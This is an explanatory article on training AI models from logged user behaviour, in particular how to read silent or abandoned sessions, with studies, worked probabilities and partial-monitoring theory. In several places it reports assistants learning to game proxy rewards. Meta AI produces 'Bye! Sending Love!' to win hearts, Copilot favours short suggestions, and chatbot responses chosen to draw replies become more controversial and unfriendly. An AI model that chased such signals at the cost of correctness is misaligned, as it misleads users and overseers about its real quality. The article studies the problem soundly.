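# Training generative AI on user behaviour when users give no signal about answer quality

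## How user behaviour becomes training data

Generative AI models produce text, images or code on request. The best known are chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. The companies that run these assistants log what people type, what the model answers and what people do next, and train later versions of the model partly on those logs. A few users rate an answer or complain about it. Far more read it and move on without comment, and the company has to decide what, if anything, to infer from that.

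### The stages of training

A language model is a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what text it produces. The first stage of training, *pretraining*, sets the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early guesses at the next word are close to random. The training program adjusts the weights slightly after each guess, and the guesses improve over a very large volume of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions, since one question often follows another on a web page.

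The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model trains on a smaller collection of requests paired with good replies and learns to imitate those replies. People or existing models have to write each example, and imitation does not measure how much better one reply is than another.

*Reinforcement learning* requires only a score for each response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company's system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the model, seen as a rule for choosing responses, is called the *policy*. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. For example, a policy asked when the local pharmacy closes might state a time from memory in seven cases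 out of ten and look it up in the other three. If looked-up answers receive higher rewards, training makes the policy look up the time more often.

In symbols, for a prompt x and a response y, a common form of the training goal is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward for π's responses. The second penalizes π for diverging from the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty's weight. Training raises whatever r computes, whether or not it matches what the designers intended.

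Much therefore depends on where r comes from. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, but no such check exists for most requests, and companies have relied on paid raters. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes human reviewers who judge several responses to the same prompt on criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy. Engineers can then train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict such judgements and score new responses automatically. User behaviour is another source of scores.

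### Log, label, update, deploy

Using a user's session to change a model takes four steps. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes all four for Meta AI.

The company first logs the conversation and any action the user took on it. In Meta AI, users can press and hold a response to give it a heart. Each logged example included up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and whether the user gave the response a heart.

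To turn user reactions into training data, Han and colleagues labelled a response 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 if not, so every answer that a user read without reacting counted as 0. They collected a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response would receive a heart. The model could then score responses that no user had seen.

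For the update, the researchers combined the heart score with scores from two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both built on paid annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions of the model. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest combined score. Each round took one to two days on 256 graphics processors.

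Meta then deployed the three versions to randomly assigned users, and each version received at least a million prompts. Hearts became 9.7% more frequent with the lower weight and 28% more frequent with the higher one. A deployed model produces new logs, so the cycle can start again. The developers of the coding tool Cursor have reported completing a cycle in about five hours.

Han and colleagues chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They describe hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction. Both hearts and return visits concern whether people like the product, without any check on whether an answer was true.

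Companies have the most freedom at the labelling step. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a method for conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant. A second language model judges each round by looking for signs of approval or rejection in the engineer's next message. If the engineer rephrases an earlier requirement, the method treats this as a rejection of the previous attempt. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also use the content of users' corrections. When a follow-up contains a correction, they have a model rewrite the original answer to reflect it, then train the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original.

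### Terms for what users do

Suppose someone asks an assistant when the local pharmacy closes, and the assistant answers "eight o'clock".

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement the user deliberately gives, such as pressing thumbs-down on an answer. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the company interprets as a judgement, such as asking the same question again in other words. Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, where clicks and views are implicit and likes and ratings are explicit. By this definition a heart is explicit feedback, although Han and colleagues call it implicit.

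A *silent session* ends with no rating, complaint, thanks or other reaction to the last answer. For example, the user reads the answer and puts the phone away. *Abandonment* means leaving a session for any reason. The person may have learned what they needed, run for a bus or given up on the assistant, and these cases look the same in the log. Search engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean a query after which the user clicks on nothing. Researchers also define the end of a session differently. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) end a search session after 30 minutes of inactivity, while other researchers have counted five seconds outside the browser as the end of a browsing session.

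*Correctness* is whether the answer is true or the task is done, regardless of what the user thinks. If a user is told that a pharmacy closes at eight when it closes at six, the answer is wrong even if the user is pleased with it. A *proxy reward* is a reward computed from something measurable that stands in for correctness. For example, an answer might earn one point whenever the user does not repeat the question. The wrong closing time earns that point because the user discovers the error only after the session has ended.

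### Why companies want behavioural data

Explicit feedback is rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled sessions from a widely used Chinese assistant. The feedback rates from these papers and from Meta are all low, although their denominators differ.

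| Product | Feedback counted | How often it occurred | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | About 0.1% of the model's messages | Han and colleagues |
| Coding assistant at Google | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | Nam and colleagues |
| Chinese AI assistant | Dislikes | 65 in about 40,000 sessions (0.16%) | Hong and colleagues |

The rate is somewhat higher when counted by person. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give ratings such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

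Even a small percentage of rated messages can produce a large dataset. When United Nations University published *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so one rating per thousand messages would give more than 2.5 million ratings a day. Selection is a harder problem than volume. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings of Claude, warns that the people who rate are a self-selected group and may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly. If so, routine answers with hard-to-notice mistakes would be among the least likely to be rated.

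Behavioural signals are far more common than explicit ratings. In the same sessions that contained 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, together about 230 for every dislike. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or annoyance in developers' follow-up messages. About 8% of turns showed one or the other, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and annoyance was about seven times as common as satisfaction. Jin and colleagues sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and found that 26.5% were renewed attempts containing some feedback and 1.25% expressed praise.

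All of these methods depend on the user doing something after receiving an answer. A third of the conversations that Nam and colleagues studied consisted of a single request, with no follow-up to analyse. Even in longer conversations, no message follows the last answer. In the sessions with the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues counted fewer than half as many negative signals as sessions, so more than half the sessions contained none.

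Another reason for companies to look beyond paid raters is that raters differ from the people who use the product. Raters follow written guidelines and judge requests that are not their own. Han and colleagues argue that this trains a model on preferences defined by researchers, while real users bring their own goals and circumstances. Jin and colleagues add that annotated data grow only with the labelling budget, whereas conversations grow with use. They also measured the diversity of requests, with higher scores meaning more variety. WildChat scored 0.865, slightly above the better of two well-known annotated datasets, which scored 0.751 and 0.848. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study conducted with eBay, likewise describe user feedback as cheap, scalable and potentially more representative. It is less representative, however,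 if only an unusual minority of users responds.

Large providers confirm that they train on user conversations. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists user interactions among the training data and states that the company may use chats when people submit feedback or otherwise give permission. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains ChatGPT further on conversations unless users opt out, and that those who opt out can still submit feedback on a response. Neither document makes clear whether the company treats a user's silence or departure as a judgement on the answer.

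### What changed from web search

Search engines learned from user behaviour long before chat assistants existed. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a results page lists separate documents, and each click or minute of reading applies to one of them. When a user skips two results and opens the third, engineers can use that comparison between documents to improve the ranking. Better rankings attract more users, whose clicks improve the rankings further.

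A generated answer offers much less to compare. The system may split the question into parts, retrieve passages for each and write a single text from them. A dislike then applies to the whole text and does not show which stage failed, so Dai and colleagues propose letting users correct individual stages. Often users take no action at all. Chang and colleagues note that click data barely exist for many chat assistants, because users seldom follow links even when an answer includes them.

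In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 to compare Google result pages with and without AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary results. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. The differences in clicking and leaving persisted after the researchers allowed for query wording and individual habits, but an observational study cannot establish that the summaries caused them.

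The change is one of degree. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), based on the same browsing data, found that around two-thirds of all searches led people to keep browsing within Google or to leave without clicking a result, whether or not a summary appeared. Clicks were also an imperfect measure of success. Hwang and colleagues, at Microsoft, asked trained judges to review recordings of search sessions, in a sample weighted towards difficult ones. The judges found that 6.5% of queries with a click had failed and that 53.2% of queries without one had succeeded. Still, a click tied the user's behaviour to a particular document, and the time spent there gave some further evidence of its value.

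### The central problem

The log records each request, the answer and what the user did next, but not whether the answer was correct. Training a model to give correct answers requires that information, so a company that trains on behaviour substitutes a number computed from the user's actions. This works only to the extent that those actions depend on correctness, and users can react to an error only if they notice it. Nam and colleagues point out that the substitute can fail in both directions, because a correct answer may frustrate a developer who does not understand it, and a plausible answer with a subtle mistake may satisfy one. In the pharmacy example, the log would show the same question, answer and silence whether the shop closed at eight or at six.

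## What a silent or abandoned session can tell you

A session can end in silence for at least five reasons. The answer may have been right, and the user had what they needed. It may have been wrong, and the user believed it. The user may have lost patience, for example with a slow answer, or lost hope of getting a good one. Or something may have interrupted them.

In *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024) describe users who leave with the answer they wanted but give no positive feedback, and users who leave because they have lost hope. They expect such ambiguous endings to be more of a problem for generative systems than for search engines. Their account does not separately cover users who believe a wrong answer. Those users are also satisfied, and they are the hardest case for anyone who wants to train on correctness.

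### Why users leave without comment

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, investigated why people give assistants so little useful feedback. They interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had mostly used assistants for simpler things such as recommendations and factual questions. The researchers derived four barriers to feedback from the interviews:

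- *Common ground:* the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user starts again or gives up instead of steering it back. Ten of the 16 complained of lost context.
- *Verifiability:* checking an answer takes so much effort that the user skips it.
- *Communication:* the user can see that something is wrong but struggles to put it into words.
- *Informativeness:* the user sends a message such as "try again", with no indication of what to change.

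Users who skip checking an answer miss its errors. One participant looked only at an answer's high-level structure and called this "more of a gut check". Another, when short of time, copied and pasted the output without thinking about feedback. A company that counts copying as acceptance would record the second case as a success even if the text was wrong.

Other participants noticed errors and left anyway. One found it faster to fix a poor reply by hand than to keep prompting, and the chat log does not record fixes made outside the chat. Another stopped giving feedback once the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. A third participant would drop a task that was not working within 15 to 20 minutes, and several switched to a different assistant. Inexperienced participants often gave up because they did not know they could correct the assistant. Sixteen interviews can show that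 people do these things, but not how often.

Interruptions are easier to count, at least in search. Stamou and Efthimiadis (2009), in *Queries without Clicks*, had 38 computer science students fill in a questionnaire after each search they made in one day. Of 908 queries, 116 led to no click. In 55 of those, the student had never intended to click, for example because they only wanted to check a spelling. In the other 61, the student had been open to clicking but usually found the results irrelevant. About six of these 61 searches ended because the student was interrupted. Interruptions may be more common on phones. *What's interrupting your search?* cites research in which people in certain mobile contexts commonly abandoned their search tasks completely.

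Some researchers nevertheless read the end of a conversation as a sign of success. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate users so that developers can test assistants on it. They write that an ending often indicates that the conversation "has run its course", for instance because the user has found the information or finished the task. Their simulator learned when to stop from about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations, each with an end marker after the last answer, so it presumably imitates users who gave up as well as those who were satisfied. For comparison, they prompted ordinary assistants to play the user and stop once the user's goal appeared to be achieved. A developer who scored an assistant by how often such simulated users stop would be assuming that people leave when the answer is good.

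### Good abandonment in web search

Search engineers faced the same ambiguity earlier. They usually counted a search without a click as a failure, until results pages began to show weather reports, exchange rates and telephone numbers directly. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term *good abandonment* for a search that ends without a click because the results page itself met the user's need.

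The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from one week of the company's logs in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They then judged from each query's wording whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A request for the dollar's value in pounds qualified, but a request for free ringtones did not, because the user wants the download itself. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that definitely or possibly qualified.

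| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds. Li and colleagues looked at the pages Google had returned and judged that the page clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the qualifying mobile queries and 56% of the qualifying PC queries. They could not check these judgements against the users' experience, because the logs didn't show what users really needed or whether the page had met that need.

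In *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), Diriye and colleagues asked users why they had abandoned queries. According to Abualsaud's University of Waterloo dissertation, 186 people at Microsoft installed a browser add-on that asked for a reason immediately after they abandoned a query. They were dissatisfied in 41% of cases and satisfied in 31%. Another 27% were abandoned for unrelated reasons, although the paper's own abstract puts that share at one in five. On these figures, a company would be wrong more often than right whether it labelled every abandoned query a success or a failure.

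Another test compares abandonment with page quality. *Good Abandonments in Factoid Queries* (Chuklin and Serdyukov, 2012) used 883 queries from the Russian search engine Yandex that asked what something is or means. Assessors judged whether each of 8,830 result snippets contained a full and readable answer. Across 137,010 searches, the correlation between abandonment and page quality was practically zero, ranging from −0.04 to +0.02 on seven different quality measures. Among the best 40% of queries it was positive but weak, at most 0.15. People probably leave both very good pages and very bad ones, so the two tendencies cancel out.

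Later researchers tried to separate good from bad abandonment by examining behaviour more closely. For *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues had 60 people look up simple facts on a phone, such as a sports score or a unit conversion, and rate their satisfaction. They trained a classifier on swipes, reading times and the sequence of queries in each session. They repeated the test on abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs, using crowd workers' estimates of the users' satisfaction. The table compares the classifier with two fixed rules.

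| Method | Correct on 461 queries from the user study | Correct on 3,489 queries from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Call every abandoned query bad | 68% | 55% |
| Call it good if the user did not rephrase | 61% | 53% |
| Best classifier | 75% | 68% |

The rule that treats silence as success did worst in both columns. The classifier did better than either rule but was still wrong about a quarter of the time in the user study and a third of the time on the logs. People found the task difficult too. The first two crowd workers to judge a query agreed on only 73% of labels. Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction.

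*Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva, 2020) reports less success with cursor movements alone. The study had only 107 cases. Given one good and one bad abandonment, its best model would pick the good one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

All of these predictors aim at satisfaction or perceived usefulness, so even a perfect one would count believed errors as successes.

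### How much silence changes the odds

A worked example shows how little a silent session may reveal about correctness. The figures are invented. Suppose that 70% of an assistant's answers are correct and that users leave silently after 80% of the correct ones. When an answer is wrong, users miss the error 60% of the time. They then behave just like users with a correct answer and leave silently 80% of the time. They notice the other 40% of errors, so the *detection rate* is 40%. Half of the users who notice an error leave silently, and the other half react. Out of 1,000 answers:

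| Answer | Number | User leaves silently | User reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 560 | 140 |
| Wrong, user misses the error | 180 | 144 | 36 |
| Wrong, user notices the error | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 764 | 236 |

Silence follows 204 of the 300 wrong answers, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is correct, given that the user left silently:

P(correct | silent) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.68 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.764 ≈ 73%

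Before looking at the user's behaviour, the company could estimate a 70% chance that the answer was correct. Silence adds only three percentage points because it is nearly as common after wrong answers (68%) as after correct ones (80%). A reaction is also weak evidence of an error. Of the 236 users who reacted, 140 (59%) had received a correct answer.

The log data from Williams and colleagues show a shift of similar size, though for satisfaction instead of correctness. The crowd workers judged that 45% of all abandoned queries had satisfied the user, compared with 49% of those the user did not rephrase.

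### Why more data does not help

A weak signal can still be useful when averaged over many sessions. Suppose a company tries two answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong, and users react to them as in the example. Users would stay silent after the correct answer 80% of the time and after the wrong one 68% of the time. A few hundred sessions with each answer would be enough to tell them apart.

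This works only if users notice the error at a reasonable rate. In practice the detection rate is unknown, and it varies from one error to another. Let *a* be the accuracy and *d* the detection rate. Users who have noticed no error leave silently 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct, and users who have noticed one do so 50% of the time. The share of silent sessions is then

0.8 − 0.3 × d × (1 − a)

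The accuracy appears only inside the product d × (1 − a), which is the share of answers containing an error that the user notices. In the example this is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Many other combinations also give 12%, such as an accuracy of 40% with a detection rate of 20%. Call the original example World A and this alternative World B:

| Per 1,000 answers | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 400 |
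| Wrong, user misses the error | 180 | 480 |
| Wrong, user notices the error | 120 | 120 |
| Silent sessions | 764 | 764 |
| Silent sessions with a correct answer | 560 (73%) | 320 (42%) |

The two logs can be identical in every request, answer, pause and follow-up message. World A's 1,000 sessions would produce the same log if only the facts outside them changed, so that 300 true answers became false and no user found out. For instance, 300 pharmacies could close at six instead of eight, while the assistant still said eight and the users still believed it.

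A learning method takes the log as input and produces a model or an estimate. If two worlds generate the same logs with the same probabilities, the method produces the same outputs with the same probabilities in both. The true accuracies, 70% and 40%, are 30 percentage points apart, so any estimate of accuracy must be wrong by at least 15 points in one of the worlds. With a million sessions, the company could measure the share of silent sessions to within about a tenth of a percentage point and still not know which world it was in.

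Recording more behaviour, such as reading time or scrolling, does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones as long as people who believe a wrong answer act like people who received a correct one. doing so requires information from outside users' behaviour, such as a reliable list of opening hours. A company with that list could check its answers directly and would not need users' reactions. It could also calculate accuracy from the log if it knew how often users notice wrong answers, but to measure that it would have to check a sample of answers.

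The same formula applies to comparisons between two versions of a model. If accuracy rises from 70% to 85% while users still notice 40% of errors, the share of silent sessions rises from 76.4% to 78.2%. The share rises by the same amount if accuracy stays at 70% but users notice only 20% of errors instead of 40%.

### Missing judgements

Statisticians classify gaps like these by what affects the chance that a value is missing. Data are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on information the analyst has. They are *missing not at random* if it depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst allows for everything on record. The distinction goes back to *Inference and Missing Data*, a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, who worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gaps.

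User feedback in the worked example is missing not at random. The *feedback propensity*, the probability that an answer draws any recorded reaction, is 20% for content users and 50% for users who noticed an error. Suppose that content users who react say thank you, and that users who react after noticing an error complain. The log then contains 176 thanks and 60 complaints. A company looking only at these reactions would conclude that 75% of users were content.

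If the company knew the two propensities, it could correct this figure. Dividing 176 by 0.2 gives 880 content users, and dividing 60 by 0.5 gives 120 who noticed an error, so the true rate of contentment is 88%. The correction accounts for users who kept their opinions to themselves, but it does not recover accuracy, which is 70% in World A and 40% in World B, because users who missed an error are counted as content.

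### Learning when the feedback hides the loss

The theory of *partial monitoring* addresses the same difficulty for a system that learns by trial and error. In the definition given in *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013), a learner repeatedly chooses an action and the environment responds with an outcome. The action and outcome together determine a loss and a feedback signal. The learner sees the signal but not necessarily the loss. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

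The pharmacy question is a small game of this kind. The pharmacy closes at either six or eight, and the assistant can answer "six" or "eight". The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Suppose no user can detect a wrong answer during the session, so the signal is always silence.

Suppose the assistant answers "eight" in a share p of T sessions. It makes pT errors if the pharmacy closes at six, and (1 − p)T errors if it closes at eight. Whatever p is, one of these numbers is at least T/2. Always giving the correct time would produce no errors, so the regret in one of the two cases is at least T/2. Since the signal never changes, the assistant cannot tell which case it is in.

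*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proves that, apart from certain degenerate cases, every game with two outcomes belongs to one of four classes. The classes differ in how fast the best possible learner's regret grows with the number of rounds, ignoring constant factors.

| Class | Growth of regret | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | 0 |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 |
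| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes, and *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to a broader family. In an easy or hard game, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the learner gains experience, but in a hopeless game no learning method achieves this.

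The pharmacy game is hopeless because no available action gives any information about the closing time. It moves into the hard class if the assistant can also telephone the pharmacy, with each call penalised as much as a wrong answer. Calling is never the best action in itself, but it reveals the closing time, so the assistant can learn by calling occasionally.

"Hopeless" describes how fast regret grows, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* points out that the amount of regret per round can still depend on the algorithm. An assistant with good prior knowledge of opening hours would make fewer errors than one without it, but silent users would not help it improve. Real products are less extreme than this game because users notice some errors. The result applies to the errors they cannot notice.

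### When silence is informative

Silence is good evidence of a correct answer when users would probably have reacted to an error. For that, they must both notice errors and respond to them. In the next table, accuracy stays at 70% and the rate of silence after correct answers stays at 80%, while the other two figures from the worked example vary.

| Errors that users notice | Users who leave silently after noticing | Silent sessions with a correct answer |
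|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% |
| 40% | 50% | 73% |
| 40% | None | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 79% |
| 100% | 10% | 95% |

The third row shows the limit of making complaints easier. Even if users reported every error they noticed, one in five silent sessions would still contain a wrong answer, because users miss 60% of errors. Silence is strong evidence of a correct answer only when users notice most errors and rarely leave without reacting to them.

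Search results can come close to this, because people can often see from the titles and snippets that a page is no use. Abualsaud describes a 2014 experiment in which Wu and colleagues controlled how many relevant documents appeared on the results page. About 42% of users abandoned the query without a click when there was one relevant document, at the top, compared with 13% when there were three and 1.6% when there were five. Leaving without a click was therefore about 26 times as common with one relevant document as with five. In the worked example, silence is only 1.2 times as common after a correct answer as after a wrong one.

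Users can also spot some faults in generated answers at once, such as a program that will not start, a translation in the wrong language or a picture that shows three people instead of two. If users normally ask for another attempt when they see such a fault, silence is good evidence that the answer did not have it. Silence is much weaker evidence about faults that take longer to find, such as a program that starts but adds up an invoice incorrectly.

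## Choosing how to label a silent session

Each session used in training needs a score, and a silent session does not have one. The company can leave silent sessions out, count them all as successes, count them all as failures, or use a classifier to estimate which ones went well. Silent sessions usually outnumber the rest, so this choice can determine which model the company ends up with.

### Four rules

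Suppose users thank the assistant, complain or leave silently. Let t, c and s be the respective shares of a policy's sessions that end in these ways, so t + c + s = 1. A thank-you scores one point and a complaint scores zero. Training then increases a different quantity under each rule for labelling silent sessions.

| Rule for silent sessions | Points for a silent session | Quantity that training raises |
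|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Not counted | t / (t + c) |
| Count them as successes | 1 | t + s, which equals 1 − c |
| Count them as failures | 0 | t |
| Let a classifier guess | g, the estimated chance of success | t + g × s, with g averaged over the silent sessions |

Dropping silent sessions rewards a model for a high share of thanks among the users who react. Counting silence as success rewards it for having the fewest complaints, since thanks and silence are scored the same. Counting silence as failure rewards it only for thanks, since a complaint is scored the same as silence.

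The first three rules are special cases of the fourth. Setting g to 1 counts every silent session as a success, and setting it to 0 counts every one as a failure. Setting g to t / (t + c) gives

t + s × t / (t + c) = t × (t + c + s) / (t + c) = t / (t + c)

which is the score from dropping them. A company that drops silent sessions therefore makes an assumption about them after all: it scores the policy as if silent users were exactly as content as the users who reacted.

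### Three policies, and the one that no rule picks

The following figures are invented. Policy A is the most accurate. Policy B makes more errors, but they are hard to notice. Policy C is as inaccurate as B, but it ends each answer with a question, such as "Does that help?", which draws replies from people who would otherwise have left.

| Per 100 sessions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85 | 60 | 60 |
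| Thanks | 20 | 15 | 45 |
| Complaints | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Silent | 75 | 83 | 45 |
| Score if silence is dropped | 80% | **88%** | 82% |
| Score if silence is success | 95 | **98** | 90 |
| Score if silence is failure | 20 | 15 | **45** |

B wins under two rules because its users rarely complain. It gives 40 wrong answers and gets two complaints, while A gives 15 wrong answers and gets five. C is as accurate as B, but it wins under the third rule because its closing question leads to three times as many thanks.

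If silent sessions are dropped, the score also rises when unhappy users stop complaining. If three of A's five complainers had left silently instead, A would score 20 out of 22, or 91%, and overtake B, even though its answers were no better.

A also never gets the highest score if a classifier gives every silent session the same value g. The scores are then 20 + 75g for A, 15 + 83g for B and 45 + 45g for C, so C is highest when g is below about 0.79 and B is highest above that.

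To pick A, the classifier has to rate A's silent sessions more highly than the others. If every thank-you followed a correct answer and every complaint a wrong one, then 65 of A's 75 silent sessions had a correct answer (87%), compared with 45 of B's 83 (54%) and 15 of C's 45 (33%). A classifier that used these rates would score the policies at 85, 60 and 60, their true accuracies. Even a slightly higher rating for A could be enough. If g is 0.80 for B and C, A needs only 0.82. But an equally slight bias towards B's style of answer would keep B in front, and the log alone is not enough to determine which way the classifier is biased. Correcting for how readily different users react would remove the advantage of C's closing question, but it would not correct for B's unnoticed errors.

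Classifiers also lack information about the user's circumstances. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*When to Show a Suggestion?*, 2024) tried to predict whether programmers would accept suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. For 1,096 suggestions, 21 programmers had reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at the time, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. Classifiers predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time without these labels and 84% with them. Ordinary logs don't contain such labels, so a classifier trained on them may rate a suggestion as poor when the programmer was just busy with something else.

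### Silence as failure

Code completion tools commonly treat silence as a rejection. The tool shows a suggestion in grey text, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab or refuse without pressing anything. In the Copilot data that Mozannar and colleagues used, a programmer rejected a suggestion by continuing to type. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an even simpler rule for Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The developers modified it to record a rejection whenever the user made other edits or let ten seconds pass without pressing Tab. A user who needs more than ten seconds to check a long suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it.

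Mozannar and colleagues suspected that a model trained to get its suggestions accepted would favour short ones. The first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion, so a tool could get more acceptances by offering a ten-line function one line at a time. To test this, they trained a model on the Copilot data to predict acceptance. They then used it to score every opening portion of the correct solution to each of 164 Python exercises, from the first token (a word or part of one) to the complete text.

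When the programmer's file contained only a description of the task, the model showed no preference for any length. When the file already contained one to three lines of the solution, the highest-rated portion lay within the first fifth of the text for more than 60 exercises, and for at least 40 it was only the first token. Every portion came from a correct solution, so errors do not explain the preference for short ones. Part of the preference may come from the training data, which included only suggestions that Copilot had displayed, many of which may have been short.

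GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with Copilot. The company optimised the original version for the highest possible acceptance rate and later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. A newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite problem of padding its completions with comments, so the developers penalised unnecessary comments.

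The coding tool Cursor uses a reward that also lets the model stay quiet. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate it with a simplified version. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 otherwise, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion above that threshold and stay quiet below it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the total number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed for the same amount of typing. Programmers gained mainly by seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

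For chat assistants, the clearest example of treating silence as failure is the Meta AI experiment, in which Han and colleagues labelled every response without a heart as 0. Their reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. However, users gave hearts mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a friendly way to end a chat. Under strong pressure to earn hearts, the assistant began to produce closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

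The same labels penalised answers that people seldom give a heart to. For example, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little effect, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A correct closing time for the pharmacy would also usually be labelled 0, because few people would give it a heart. Helpfulness scores also fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

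### Rewards for keeping the conversation going

A related label counts any further message as a success and leaving as a failure. Training then raises t + c, the share of users who reply at all, so complaints now add to the score. In the example above, C again scores highest, with 55 against 25 for A and 17 for B.

Developers of social chatbots tested such rewards on models now several generations old. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot and the users' replies. They trained separate classifiers to predict whether the user would reply at all, write a long reply or respond with joy. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 20 candidate responses and one of the classifiers picked from them. Crowd workers compared the chosen responses with those of the original chatbot, and a language model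 checked them for unwanted traits.

| Method of choosing a response | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable of 20 candidates | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User likely to reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply likely to have 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
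| Reply likely to be joyful and have five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

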